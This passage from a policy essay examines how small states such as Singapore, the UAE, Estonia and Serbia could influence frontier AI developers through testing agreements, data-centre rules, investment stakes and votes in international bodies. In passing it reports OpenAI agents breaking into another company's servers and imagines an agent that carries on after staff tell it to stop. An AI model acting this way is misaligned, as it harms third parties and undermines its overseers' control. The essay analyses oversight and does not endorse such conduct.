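Singapore's testing methods may be more likely to bind developers through the EU. The EU AI Office ran some of the cyber evaluations in the agent exercise, and it can act on its own findings. If it adopted a marking guide or a set of translated prompts that Singapore had helped to develop, a voluntary method would have legal consequences across the EU. There is no public evidence yet that the Office has done so in a case against a developer.

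### Agreements with developers

Singapore has begun to deal directly with frontier developers. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the government and Microsoft signed an agreement in June to work together on testing frontier models. The agreement came amid concern over Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown software flaws by itself and write code to exploit them.

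Anthropic signed its own memorandum with the digital ministry on 14 October 2026, when it opened an office in Singapore. *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026) describes a promise of technical exchanges on evaluating the company's models. Anthropic's co-founder Ben Mann said that when the company trains a new model, "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are". That is a good reason to let outsiders test models early, but Michael Sellitto, the company's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models. Under this agreement, Singapore's testers will probably find problems after customers have started using a model, when the problems are harder to fix and may already have caused some harm.

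The memorandum also covers incident response, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026). This could be more valuable than the exchanges. The day before the signing, Singapore's national security minister, K. Shanmugam, said that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier developers for more transparency and cooperation on AI threats, according to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026). Sellitto replied that Anthropic would share information about cyber incidents as quickly as it responsibly could. Anthropic decides what "responsibly" means, and neither Sellitto's promise nor the public accounts of the memorandum include a deadline.

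These agreements are the clearest change in developers' conduct so far, but the change is modest. Anthropic and Microsoft will spend staff time on Singapore's questions that they might have spent on something else. I have found no documented case of a developer retraining a model, adding a safeguard or delaying a release because of a Singaporean test or request. Developers may make such changes privately, since one that fixed a model's weakness in Malay after a joint test would have little reason to announce the weakness. But changes that nobody can see are poor evidence for advising other small states to follow Singapore's approach.

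It would also be hard to separate Singapore's influence from everyone else's. Anthropic already works with other governments' institutes, and Mann mentioned them alongside Singapore's. Documenting Singapore's influence would require specific evidence, such as release notes linking a change in training to a joint test, or a safeguard that a developer introduced first for languages the network had tested.

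### How much of this can another small state copy?

AI companies have reasons to partner with Singapore that have little to do with safety. Its sovereign wealth fund, GIC, led a $30 billion investment round in Anthropic in February 2026. Koh reports that more than 1,500 officers of the government's technology agency use Anthropic's coding assistant, and that Singapore ranks second of 121 countries in use of Claude relative to population. A company has good commercial reasons to sign a friendly agreement with such an investor and customer, whereas Serbia could sign the same text and get much less attention.

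Singapore's neutrality is equally hard to reproduce. The physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise the 2025 conference, said at the time that Singapore was one of the few countries on good terms with both East and West. It has spent decades building those relations, and researchers from both sides can travel there without much political trouble. Estonia belongs to NATO and the EU, so few people in Beijing would regard it as neutral. Serbia is closer to Singapore's position in one respect, since it has warm relations with China while negotiating to join the EU. It also hosted a summit of the Global Partnership on AI in Belgrade in December 2024. But joining the EU will require Serbia to align its foreign policy with the bloc's, so it may lose that advantage.

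The language work is much easier to copy. Kenya is far poorer than Singapore, yet its testers took part in both exercises and wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents. Serbia could start without joining the network, because the prompts and Moonshot are public. Suppose a translator needs five minutes for each of the 699 prompts, and two people each spend three minutes on every reply from two models:

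- translation: 699 × 5 minutes ≈ 58 hours
- marking: 699 × 2 models × 2 people × 3 minutes ≈ 140 hours

That is about 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work, plus a small bill for running the models. A real project would take longer, since the translators would have to replace Japanese names and foreign laws with Serbian ones. When Canadian testers judged Cantonese replies under Canadian law, they found that some prompts no longer described anything harmful.

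The result would be a set of checked failures in Serbian that a developer could reproduce and use in training. To test models on biological weapons, Serbia would need different prompts, secure storage for them, and specialists who could tell a harmless answer from a dangerous one. It would be most practical for the AI Office or the British institute to supply the test and the specialists, and for Serbia to supply Serbian speakers with a security clearance.

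## The United Arab Emirates: hosting computing power and investing in developers

Singapore can test an unreleased frontier model only if the developer agrees, and a developer that refuses loses little. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has more to bargain with because it supplies computing power and capital, and frontier developers want a lot of both. It could in principle offer either on condition that a developer behaves more safely.

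### What the UAE has built and bought

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments announced a 5-gigawatt campus of AI data centres. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such project outside the United States. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the work with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first phase, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster.

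Most of the campus hasn't been built yet. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, a G42 company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, 4% of the planned total, and is now commissioning them. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman is close to completion.

In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. In response, officials now expect to spread the later phases across the country and may put some buildings underground, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

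The United States attaches conditions to the chips. Reuters reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate data centres in the United States in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. US law keeps export licences confidential, so outsiders cannot check exactly what G42 has to report.

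The Emirati money comes mainly through MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm that G42 helped found. *UAE's MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (Ya Libnan, 2026) and *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese) describe MGX's part in this year's largest deals.

| Developer | Deal in 2026 | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | $20 billion round, January | Took part |
| Anthropic | $30 billion round, February | Co-led |
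| OpenAI | $122 billion round, March | Co-led |
| Anthropic | $65 billion round, May | Took part |
| Anthropic | Stock market listing, November | Bought more shares |

### Rules at the data centre

A frontier developer can train a model in Virginia without dealing with Emirati law, but if it uses a data centre in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati government can regulate that site. The government could set security standards to protect model weights from theft, require the operator to register any training run above a certain size, and require reports of serious incidents involving models that run there.

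*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) makes the general case for regulating AI through the companies that supply computing power, because they can keep records and verify what developers say. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained certain large models, but it had not taken effect when President Biden left office.

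Registering training runs would achieve nothing if nobody trained frontier models in the UAE, and so far there is no public sign that anyone does. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. He was describing inference, the everyday use of trained models.

The site could still be used for training. Suppose each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, and performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Then:

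- 200 megawatts ÷ 2 kilowatts = 100,000 chips
- 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The first two buildings could therefore train a model to California's frontier threshold in less than two weeks. Even with 35,000 chips, it would take only about 33 days. The largest models need much more computing power than the threshold, but a run at ten times the threshold would take only about four months in the two buildings.

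*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a common division of the world into a "Compute North", which has enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South", which can mainly run finished models, and a "Compute Desert", which can do neither. The Abu Dhabi campus would have enough capacity to develop AI but, at least initially, would mainly run finished models. A registration law might still be worth passing, since it would impose little burden while nobody was training models there and would already be in force if somebody started.

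### What the operator can see

A data centre operator can tell a lot about a computing job without reading the customer's data. In a typical training run, thousands of chips exchange results constantly for weeks. When a company serves a finished model to users (inference), smaller groups of chips work separately, and demand rises and falls over the users' day. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that cloud providers can use such information to distinguish training from inference and to estimate how much computing a customer has used.

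Training is getting harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because developers now do much of it by having a model attempt problems and rewarding the good attempts, and the attempts look like ordinary use. A developer could also divide a training run between data centres in Abu Dhabi and Texas, so that neither operator saw enough computing to reach the threshold. Information about computing use also doesn't show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen.

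The value of an Emirati reporting law would also depend on which companies it binds. Khazna owns the buildings and can measure electricity, so a law that bound only Khazna would produce little more than power readings. When the partners announced Stargate UAE, they said that OpenAI and Oracle would operate it, so those two American companies will know which chips are running which jobs. Only OpenAI would normally see what its models and users write.

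Incident reports may be the most useful of the three requirements. Suppose an agent running in Abu Dhabi breaks into another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. The data centre operator's network logs might show the unusual traffic even if the developer missed it or chose not to report it. The EU and California require developers to report certain incidents but rely mostly on the developer's own account, so a report from the data centre would give officials a second source.

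### Whether developers could go elsewhere

Software is easy to move. *Beyond Training* (2026) rates restricting inference to chosen countries or data centres as "currently deployable", and large cloud companies already let customers choose a region. The same controls would let a developer keep Emirati government work in Abu Dhabi and send everything else to a country with fewer rules.

A developer needs spare chips to do that, and developers rarely have many. OpenAI and its partners originally planned 10 gigawatts of Stargate capacity in the United States. The first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal 2% of that, and the full first phase would equal 10%. This capacity gives the UAE far more leverage than Serbia gets from the 0.16% of revenue assumed earlier, though a developer could still manage without it.

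Singapore's experience shows how a small host can set conditions and how companies can avoid them. It stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they used so much land and electricity. When it reopened applications in 2022, companies competed to meet strict energy-efficiency requirements, and four proposals won about 80 megawatts of capacity between them. But during the pause, many data-centre developers had turned to Johor, just across the border in Malaysia.

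Timing also affects a host's bargaining power. Economists have observed that a mining company has the stronger position before it digs, and the host government has it afterwards, because the company cannot take the mine away. They call this the "obsolescing bargain". But in Abu Dhabi an Emirati company has put up the buildings, so the UAE also loses if a tenant leaves, and the war makes tenants harder to replace. The UAE would do better to write safety conditions into contracts before it builds the next phase than to impose them on companies that have already moved in.

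### How much room the American conditions leave

The UAE controls the land, but American companies supply the chips and will run much of the computing. *Beyond Training* cites research that distinguishes three levels of control over computing power: the territory, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip maker. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that legal jurisdiction over a data centre doesn't necessarily bring control of it. A government can also claim authority through the operator's nationality, which gives the US government some legal authority over Oracle's and OpenAI's work in Abu Dhabi.

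The United States can also refuse the next shipment of chips. The UAE could still require tighter physical security or reports of break-ins, since American officials would welcome or ignore such rules. It would have much less freedom to inspect a developer's weights or read its customers' conversations, because American officials would see a law giving a foreign government that access as the kind of leak their own conditions are meant to prevent.

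*Governing Through the Cloud* warns that companies operating in several countries may face contradictory rules, and that distrust of foreign oversight could make a host's data centres less competitive. It suggests common standards that protect privacy, including the use of technology that keeps data encrypted while a chip processes it. An operator could then report the size of a training run but would be unable to hand over its contents. The UAE could propose such a standard jointly with the United States, but how much it could require would still depend on American approval.

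### What a stake in a developer can buy

On 19 November 2026, shortly after Anthropic's shares began trading, MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its investment in the company, according to Varghese. If the market valued Anthropic at around the $965 billion of its May round, that gain would equal about 2% of the company. MGX's whole stake is somewhat larger, but clearly a minority holding.

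Such a holding gives limited influence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that Anthropic created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. Under US national security law, a foreign investment in sensitive technology can also come under federal review if it includes a board seat, access to unpublished technical information or a say in important decisions, so staying passive is usually easier.

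MGX could instead refuse to invest again unless a developer made some safety commitment. But the four private rounds in the table raised $237 billion, and MGX's entire $49 billion fund would have covered only about a fifth of that, so other investors would probably have replaced it. MGX said its money would help Anthropic continue "investment in safety and interpretability research", but it was describing the company's plans and made no public demand.

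In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for accepting Gulf money as a purely financial investment, but conceded that the prospect of future funding rounds could give investors some soft power. He worried about what Gulf governments might ask for, though the example he had in mind was not a request for more safety.

There is no well-documented case of a shareholder using a stake in a frontier developer to make a model safer. The nearest examples are weaker or point the other way:

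- Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 because of his concern about AI safety. He chose a company that already shared it, so it is hard to say what his money changed.
- In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a proposal for Apple to report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, and it did not concern frontier risk.
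- When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it, investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

A government that owns shares in a developer could sue its directors, though none seems to have done so. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies the company as a Delaware public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over a failure to do so if they own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. MGX easily qualifies, and even Serbia could afford a $2 million stake. A court would give the directors wide discretion, so the suit would probably fail unless they had ignored safety altogether. But it could make them explain their decisions,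 and a government wouldn't need the US government's permission to bring it.

### Strong prohibitions in weak documents

On paper, the UAE has gone further than most countries in banning dangerous AI. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions in twenty jurisdictions. Only 24 of them concern what a system is able to do, and ten of those are Emirati. Nearly three-quarters of the prohibitions on loss of control also come from Emirati documents, such as ethics guidelines under which AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people.

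Testers could look for such capabilities before a model's release, but nearly all of the ten prohibitions are in ethics guidance, which is voluntary. Schwab and colleagues add that no prohibition in the entire study states how capable a system must be before the ban applies. A developer could therefore agree with the Emirati guidelines that its model should not deceive people, but not know which test would show that it does.

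The country has 32 relevant provisions, but none requires anyone to report a serious incident. If an agent on the campus deceived somebody, that would breach the guidelines, and nobody would have to tell the government.

### Certificates in Dubai's financial district

The UAE's only binding provisions in the study come from the 2023 data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own commercial laws and courts. They prohibit some commercial uses of autonomous systems that process personal data unless the systems meet certain conditions, including that people keep control of the system.

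At first companies had no approved way to prove that they met the 2023 conditions. In 2026 the DIFC's data protection commissioner introduced a certification scheme. The commissioner accredits independent bodies to examine companies' systems against the conditions, and a company can use the resulting certificate to show that it complies. Schwab and colleagues call this the most explicit arrangement for third-party certification in their sample. They also treat it as a model for other countries, because the commissioner used powers the office already had to add one missing part that made an existing prohibition usable.

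Suppose a wealth manager in the district wants an AI agent to review clients' finances and act on the results. A certifier might find that the agent carries on after staff tell it to stop. The manager would then have to fix the problem or do without the agent, and might complain to the American company that made the model. The finding could be useful evidence about loss of control. But the manager could probably meet the certifier's condition without changing the model, by adding a switch that cuts the agent off from clients' accounts.

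The scheme covers only companies in one district of Dubai, and only their systems that use personal data. It does not apply to the campus in Abu Dhabi, where the frontier models will run.

### The new federal authority

In June 2026 the UAE created a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, one of the two Emirati bodies in the study with enforcement powers. It is unclear what the authority would enforce against a developer, since all the federal rules on general-purpose AI in the study are guidance or strategy. Ata describes the authority's work mainly as national AI strategy, data governance and better digital services in *New federal body to lead UAE's AI and digital government agenda*.

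The government has since issued a binding law, but it applies only to its own officials. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a December decree requires human review of decisions, recommendations and procedures that AI generates, and forbids AI systems from taking over the powers of government authorities. The law, which is too recent for the study to cover, may protect people from careless automation, but it regulates how federal bodies use a model, not how the developer trains it.

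The other Emirati body with enforcement powers is Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, was its chairman when it was founded in 2024. He also controls G42, and the newspaper Al Bayan reported in October 2026 that he chaired MGX's board. Singapore and Malta each have one agency that both promotes and regulates technology, while in Abu Dhabi one man has had a leading role in the regulator, the company hosting computing power and the investor. He could get a safety rule adopted very quickly, but the rule might impose costs on companies he controls or invests in.

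### Would the UAE accept limits on growth?

A sceptic would say that a state with so much money in AI will never restrain it. The government wants AI to replace part of its income from oil. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export industry, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. The UAE also has reason to avoid annoying the companies that will use its data centres and the US government, which licenses the chips it imports.

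The UAE's alignment with the United States has come with security obligations. G42 began removing Chinese hardware in 2023 and sold its holdings in Chinese companies to keep access to American technology. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that the US and UAE governments supported. The promise to cut AI ties with China went further than these steps. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, lists alignment with an AI superpower as one of four strategies for middle powers.

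The UAE accepts expensive constraints when it gets chips in return, but all of these constraints came from Washington and were meant to keep technology away from China. They may make model weights harder to steal, which matters because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. They don't require a developer to test for dangerous capabilities, and a developer would have had to protect its weights in Texas too. Part of the security work in Abu Dhabi reduces a risk created by the decision to build there, since each additional site with a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from, and this one is near an air base that Iran has attacked.

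The record still suggests that a safety rule requiring incident reports from operators could realistically be added. American officials could make these reports a condition of supplying future chips, or the UAE could offer them to make its sites more trustworthy. Khazna is already preparing the next phase of the campus, and a reporting clause would be easiest to agree on before the tenants sign.

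## Votes in coalitions: the EU Council, treaties and the United Nations

Few small states have data centres that developers want to use, but nearly all have a vote in some international body. Estonia votes on EU laws, Serbia can help bring a European treaty into force, and each of the four test cases has one vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the same as the United States. The value of each vote depends on how the body counts votes and who has to obey the result.

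| Body or treaty | What a text needs | Could small states pass it alone? | Could they block it? | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of the EU | 15 of 27 states, with 65% of the population | No | Yes, if thirteen oppose it | Companies and governments in the EU market |
| UN General Assembly | A majority of the states voting | Yes | Yes | No state |
| UN Security Council | 9 of 15 members and no veto | No | Yes, if seven withhold support | All states |
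| UN conventional weapons talks | Agreement of all parties | No | Yes, one objection is enough | States that ratify |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five ratifications, three of them by Council of Europe members | Yes | No | States that ratify |

Small states have enough votes to pass a text on their own only where the text can't bind a country that rejects it. The Security Council can bind every country, and both Estonia (2020–21) and the UAE (2022–23) have served terms on it, but the United States and China can each veto its resolutions. An EU law binds American developers that sell in Europe even if the US government objects, but small states need the votes of large ones to pass it.

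### The arithmetic of an EU law

The Council of the EU, where one minister from each member state votes, passes most laws jointly with the European Parliament. Under its usual rule, a law needs the support of at least 55% of member states (15 of 27), representing at least 65% of the EU's population. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against. *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the population figures for 2026.

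The thirteen smallest members, from Malta up to Bulgaria, have a combined 43.3 million people, or 9.6% of the EU's population. If all thirteen refuse to support a law, it fails because the remaining fourteen states are too few to pass it, even though they represent nine-tenths of the population.

Passing a law is much harder for them. The 22 smallest members easily meet the first condition but have only 34% of the population, because Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland have the other 66%. The thirteen smallest could pass a law together with the four largest:

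9.6% + 18.5% (Germany) + 15.2% (France) + 13.2% (Italy) + 10.9% (Spain) ≈ 67.3%

With Poland in place of Spain, the group would have 64.7% and fall short by about 1.35 million people, almost exactly the population of Estonia.

Estonia has 0.3% of the EU's population but one of its 27 votes, or 3.7%, so it has about twelve times as much weight in the count of states as in the count of population. It also benefits from the rule that states with more than 35% of the population can block a law only if at least four states oppose it. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly 47% but still need a fourth state, which could be as small as Malta.

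That rule could have affected the regulation of frontier models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules for what were then called foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. One small state could have given them the votes to block the Act. The three accepted a compromise instead, and in February 2024 the ambassadors of all 27 states approved a text with binding duties for the most capable models. Nobody knows whether a fourth government would have joined them, since ministers usually negotiate until nearly everyone agrees.

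Blocking power could still be useful, because a law that weakened Article 55 would need the same majority as any other law. Thirteen small states could stop it and keep the duties in force across the EU. That would protect the duties from repeal far better than a copy in Serbian law. But thirteen governments would have to think the duties worth defending, and blocking an amendment doesn't make the AI Office enforce the existing text.

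The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25 operations through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The Council can block the change only if a qualified majority of governments votes against it, so the thirteen smallest member states could not do so alone.

### What Estonia has done with its vote

Estonia was initially sceptical of strict rules. In October 2020, before the Commission had proposed the AI Act, it joined Denmark and twelve other member states in a paper that recommended voluntary measures and warned against classifying too many systems as high-risk. It later supported the Act, as did all the other member states.

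The Estonian government set out its position on the Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendments to the Act, in a letter to parliament, Riigikantselei's *Eesti seisukohad EL digivaldkonna lihtsustamise koondpaketi kohta (Omnibus VII)* (2026) ("Estonia's positions on the EU digital simplification package"). It supported letting the AI Office supervise general-purpose models and AI systems on very large platforms, but only for cross-border and systemic risks that a member state cannot handle alone. It also wanted fixed starting dates for the high-risk rules instead of the flexible ones the Commission had proposed. The letter contains no request for stricter duties on frontier developers.

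Estonia wanted fixed dates and the final law has them, but Estonia can't take much credit. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), which collects written comments from 21 governments, shows that Denmark and Ireland wanted them too. The final law divides supervision mostly by who built a product, whereas Estonia wanted to divide it by the kind of risk. Estonia described its comments as initial thoughts and entered a "parliamentary scrutiny reservation", meaning that its parliament had not finished examining the matter. Its detailed drafting concerned AI training for staff. It wanted governments to help companies provide this training instead of taking over the duty themselves.

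A small delegation also has to compete for attention. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* reports that comments on an earlier draft filled 226 pages.

The same negotiations produced the new ban on sexual deepfakes and child abuse imagery. Spain proposed a ban of this kind in the Council. Ireland and Slovenia supported the aim in their comments, while Finland worried that new prohibitions would delay the whole package. Spain is a large state, but writing an amendment takes only a few lawyers, so Estonia could propose one requiring developers to test whether their models refuse dangerous requests in all 24 official EU languages, including Estonian. No current statute specifies this testing. If the amendment became law, it would bind frontier developers directly and the AI Office could enforce it.

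### Chairing the Council and sitting on the AI Board

A small state has the most influence in the Council when it holds the presidency, which rotates every six months. The presidency chairs most meetings, writes the compromise texts and negotiates with Parliament. Cyprus, with 0.2% of the EU's population, held it in the first half of 2026. It reached a deal with Parliament on the Omnibus on 7 May, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The Council adopted the law on 29 June, a day before the Cypriot presidency ended.

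Other governments expect the chair to be neutral, but the chair can still write the first version of a new clause. Slovenia, which has 2.1 million people, did this for general-purpose AI in November 2021, during its presidency. It added these systems to the Commission's draft mainly to specify that the Act would not automatically apply to them, and later presidencies added duties. A small state in the chair can therefore put a subject on the agenda but can't control what larger states do with it afterwards.

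With 27 members, each state holds the Council presidency about once every thirteen and a half years. Estonia last held it in 2017, before negotiations on the AI Act began.

Estonia has a permanent seat on the European AI Board, which advises the Commission on applying the Act. Every member state has one representative there, so Estonia counts as much as Germany. The Board cannot give developers orders, but the AI Office must consult it before using the Office's formal power to evaluate a general-purpose model. An Estonian official with good incident records could use that consultation to suggest what the evaluators should look for, which might matter more than Estonia's 0.3% in a formal vote.

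Serbia has neither a minister in the Council nor a representative on the Board. If it joined the EU today, it would have about 1.4% of the EU's population, nearly five times Estonia's share. Until it joins, it can ask a member such as Croatia or Slovenia to raise a problem on its behalf, but that government will have its own priorities.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

Serbia belongs to the Council of Europe, the 46-member human rights organisation. In September 2024 the Council opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the treaty will enter into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Each ratification counts equally, regardless of the signatory's population.

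By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, according to the Dutch government's treaty database, Overheid.nl. Many of these states are small, including Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro and San Marino. Serbia, Singapore and the UAE have not signed, though four of Serbia's neighbours have. Estonia takes part through the EU, which ratified in May 2026 and is the only signatory to have done so.

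Four more ratifications would bring the binding AI treaty into force. Unusually, very small states could supply all four without any larger state: Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino. Together they have only about 550,000 people, slightly fewer than Malta.

The convention would have little effect on frontier developers. It binds states, which must take measures to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Article 16 requires them to have measures for assessing and reducing AI risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate", and to consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban (Council of Europe, 2024). These duties cover AI systems in general, with no separate class for the most capable models, so there is no compute threshold and no required test for biological or loss-of-control risks.

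Article 3 narrows the effect further. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities, but for private companies it can choose between applying the same principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence. It also excludes most research on unreleased systems, which covers much of what happens inside a frontier developer. The EU declared on ratifying that it would apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so a developer that already complies with the Act has nothing new to do. Critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* also said the treaty lacked enforcement mechanisms.

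The United States signed the treaty in the last months of the Biden administration but has not ratified it, and China has not signed. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate the treaty, as Schwab and colleagues note, but none came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia.

The convention may become more useful after it enters into force. Its parties will meet in a conference that can discuss amendments and additions, and they must exchange relevant information about AI risks, including risks that arise in research and in private companies. San Marino would have a seat at that conference and could propose an extra agreement on frontier models. Governments would still have to negotiate that agreement, and it would bind only those that accepted it.

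### Majorities at the United Nations

More than half of the General Assembly's 193 members belong to the Forum of Small States, so they could pass most resolutions by themselves if they voted together. They rarely have reason to, because the forum is informal, its members disagree about many things, and the Assembly's resolutions on subjects such as AI safety are only recommendations.

The Assembly can still create institutions that a great power opposes. In August 2025, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain, it agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments. In February 2026 it approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The Singapore Consensus, by contrast, depended on researchers choosing to take part.

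The panel's job is to summarise the evidence on the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. It cannot inspect a model or demand data from a developer, and the resolution forbids it to prescribe policy. Its reports could give a ministry with three officials a reliable account of frontier risk that it could not produce itself. The reports would lead to changes in a model only if a regulator such as the AI Office acted on them or a developer learned something new from them.

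Recorded votes also show where governments stand. In November 2025 a General Assembly committee voted 156 to five in favour of a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The United States and Russia were among the five against. A year later, the same two countries frustrated a similar majority in Geneva, where the decision rule was different.

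### Consensus in Geneva

Governments negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that requires consensus for all decisions. In November 2026 the parties held a review conference at which many hoped to begin negotiations on a binding treaty. Halfway through, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour. Seven countries, including small ones such as Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, led the effort and wanted the negotiations finished within a year.

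The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva ended early on 21 November. The parties agreed to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the result to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

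Consensus formally gives Panama as much power as Russia, since either can block a decision. But blocking is of little use to Panama, which wants a new rule, and greatly helps a state that is content without one. A consensus body on frontier AI would have the same bias. The United States and China could each block any limit on their developers, while a small state could only block an agreement between them, which it would seldom want to do.

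When a few states block consensus, the others can sometimes get around them by moving the text to another body. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to three. Adoption did not oblige any state to join. China, which had abstained, joined in 2020, but the United States signed the treaty without ratifying it and announced in 2019 that it never would.

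### Red lines

Some advocates want governments to begin with a few prohibitions that nearly everyone could accept. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa presented at the opening of the General Assembly's annual debates in September 2025, urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. Its examples included bans on AI control of nuclear weapons and on systems that copy themselves without permission. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. Less than four weeks before the deadline, governments have not reached a general agreement on such limits.

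A few red lines should be easier to negotiate than a full code for developers, and rivals may share an interest in some of them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But this was a political statement by two great powers, and no other state voted on it.

Most people would support a ban on models that help terrorists make a pathogen, but it is hard to define when a model has violated it. An inspector needs to know how much help is too much and which test measures it. Suppose a model answers ordinary biology questions correctly and also saves an untrained person some weeks of work on a dangerous virus. One government might call that a breach, while another might see it as the same help a good textbook gives.

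A small state could contribute here before any treaty exists. Schwab and colleagues think that middle powers acting individually cannot write treaties that constrain frontier developers, but can build the practical arrangements such treaties would need. Singapore and its partners already write test prompts and marking guides. They could do the same for a proposed red line if they had secure facilities and the right specialists. The General Assembly could endorse the result, though developers would still have no duty to use it.

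Schwab and colleagues summarise a Chatham House argument that meaningful global coordination becomes possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where institutions already exist to build on. If that is right, a tested definition could be of little use for years, then become very useful in the month after such a crisis.

### A coalition with something to withhold

Conjecture, an AI company in London, and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed that middle powers go much further than a declaration and form a coalition against the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would ban its development at home, monitor one another, and restrict trade in AI hardware with non-members. Countries would lose more by refusing to join as the coalition grew.

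This proposal is at least right that votes alone will not persuade the United States or China. Some middle powers have things that frontier developers need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips, and South Korean firms supply much of the memory. If these countries acted together, they could slow frontier development considerably.

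But they would have to do so against their main military ally. Taiwan and South Korea depend on American protection, and ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington legal ways to respond. The Netherlands restricted exports of these machines to China after American pressure. A Dutch government seems much less likely to use the same controls against the United States, especially if it feared that Taiwan or South Korea would drop out first. Leicht's complaint that such plans harden American opposition also has some force here, because the coalition's stated purpose would be to constrain American companies.

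With a few exceptions, small states would add little more than their signatures to this coalition. Singapore is a major trading centre for chips and could help stop smuggling around an embargo. In 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia hardware. The UAE could refuse to host certain training runs, but the United States sets the terms on which it gets chips. Serbia and Estonia could sign, which might encourage other states to join, but a developer would lose almost nothing as a result of their signing.

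### Treaties that great powers refuse to join

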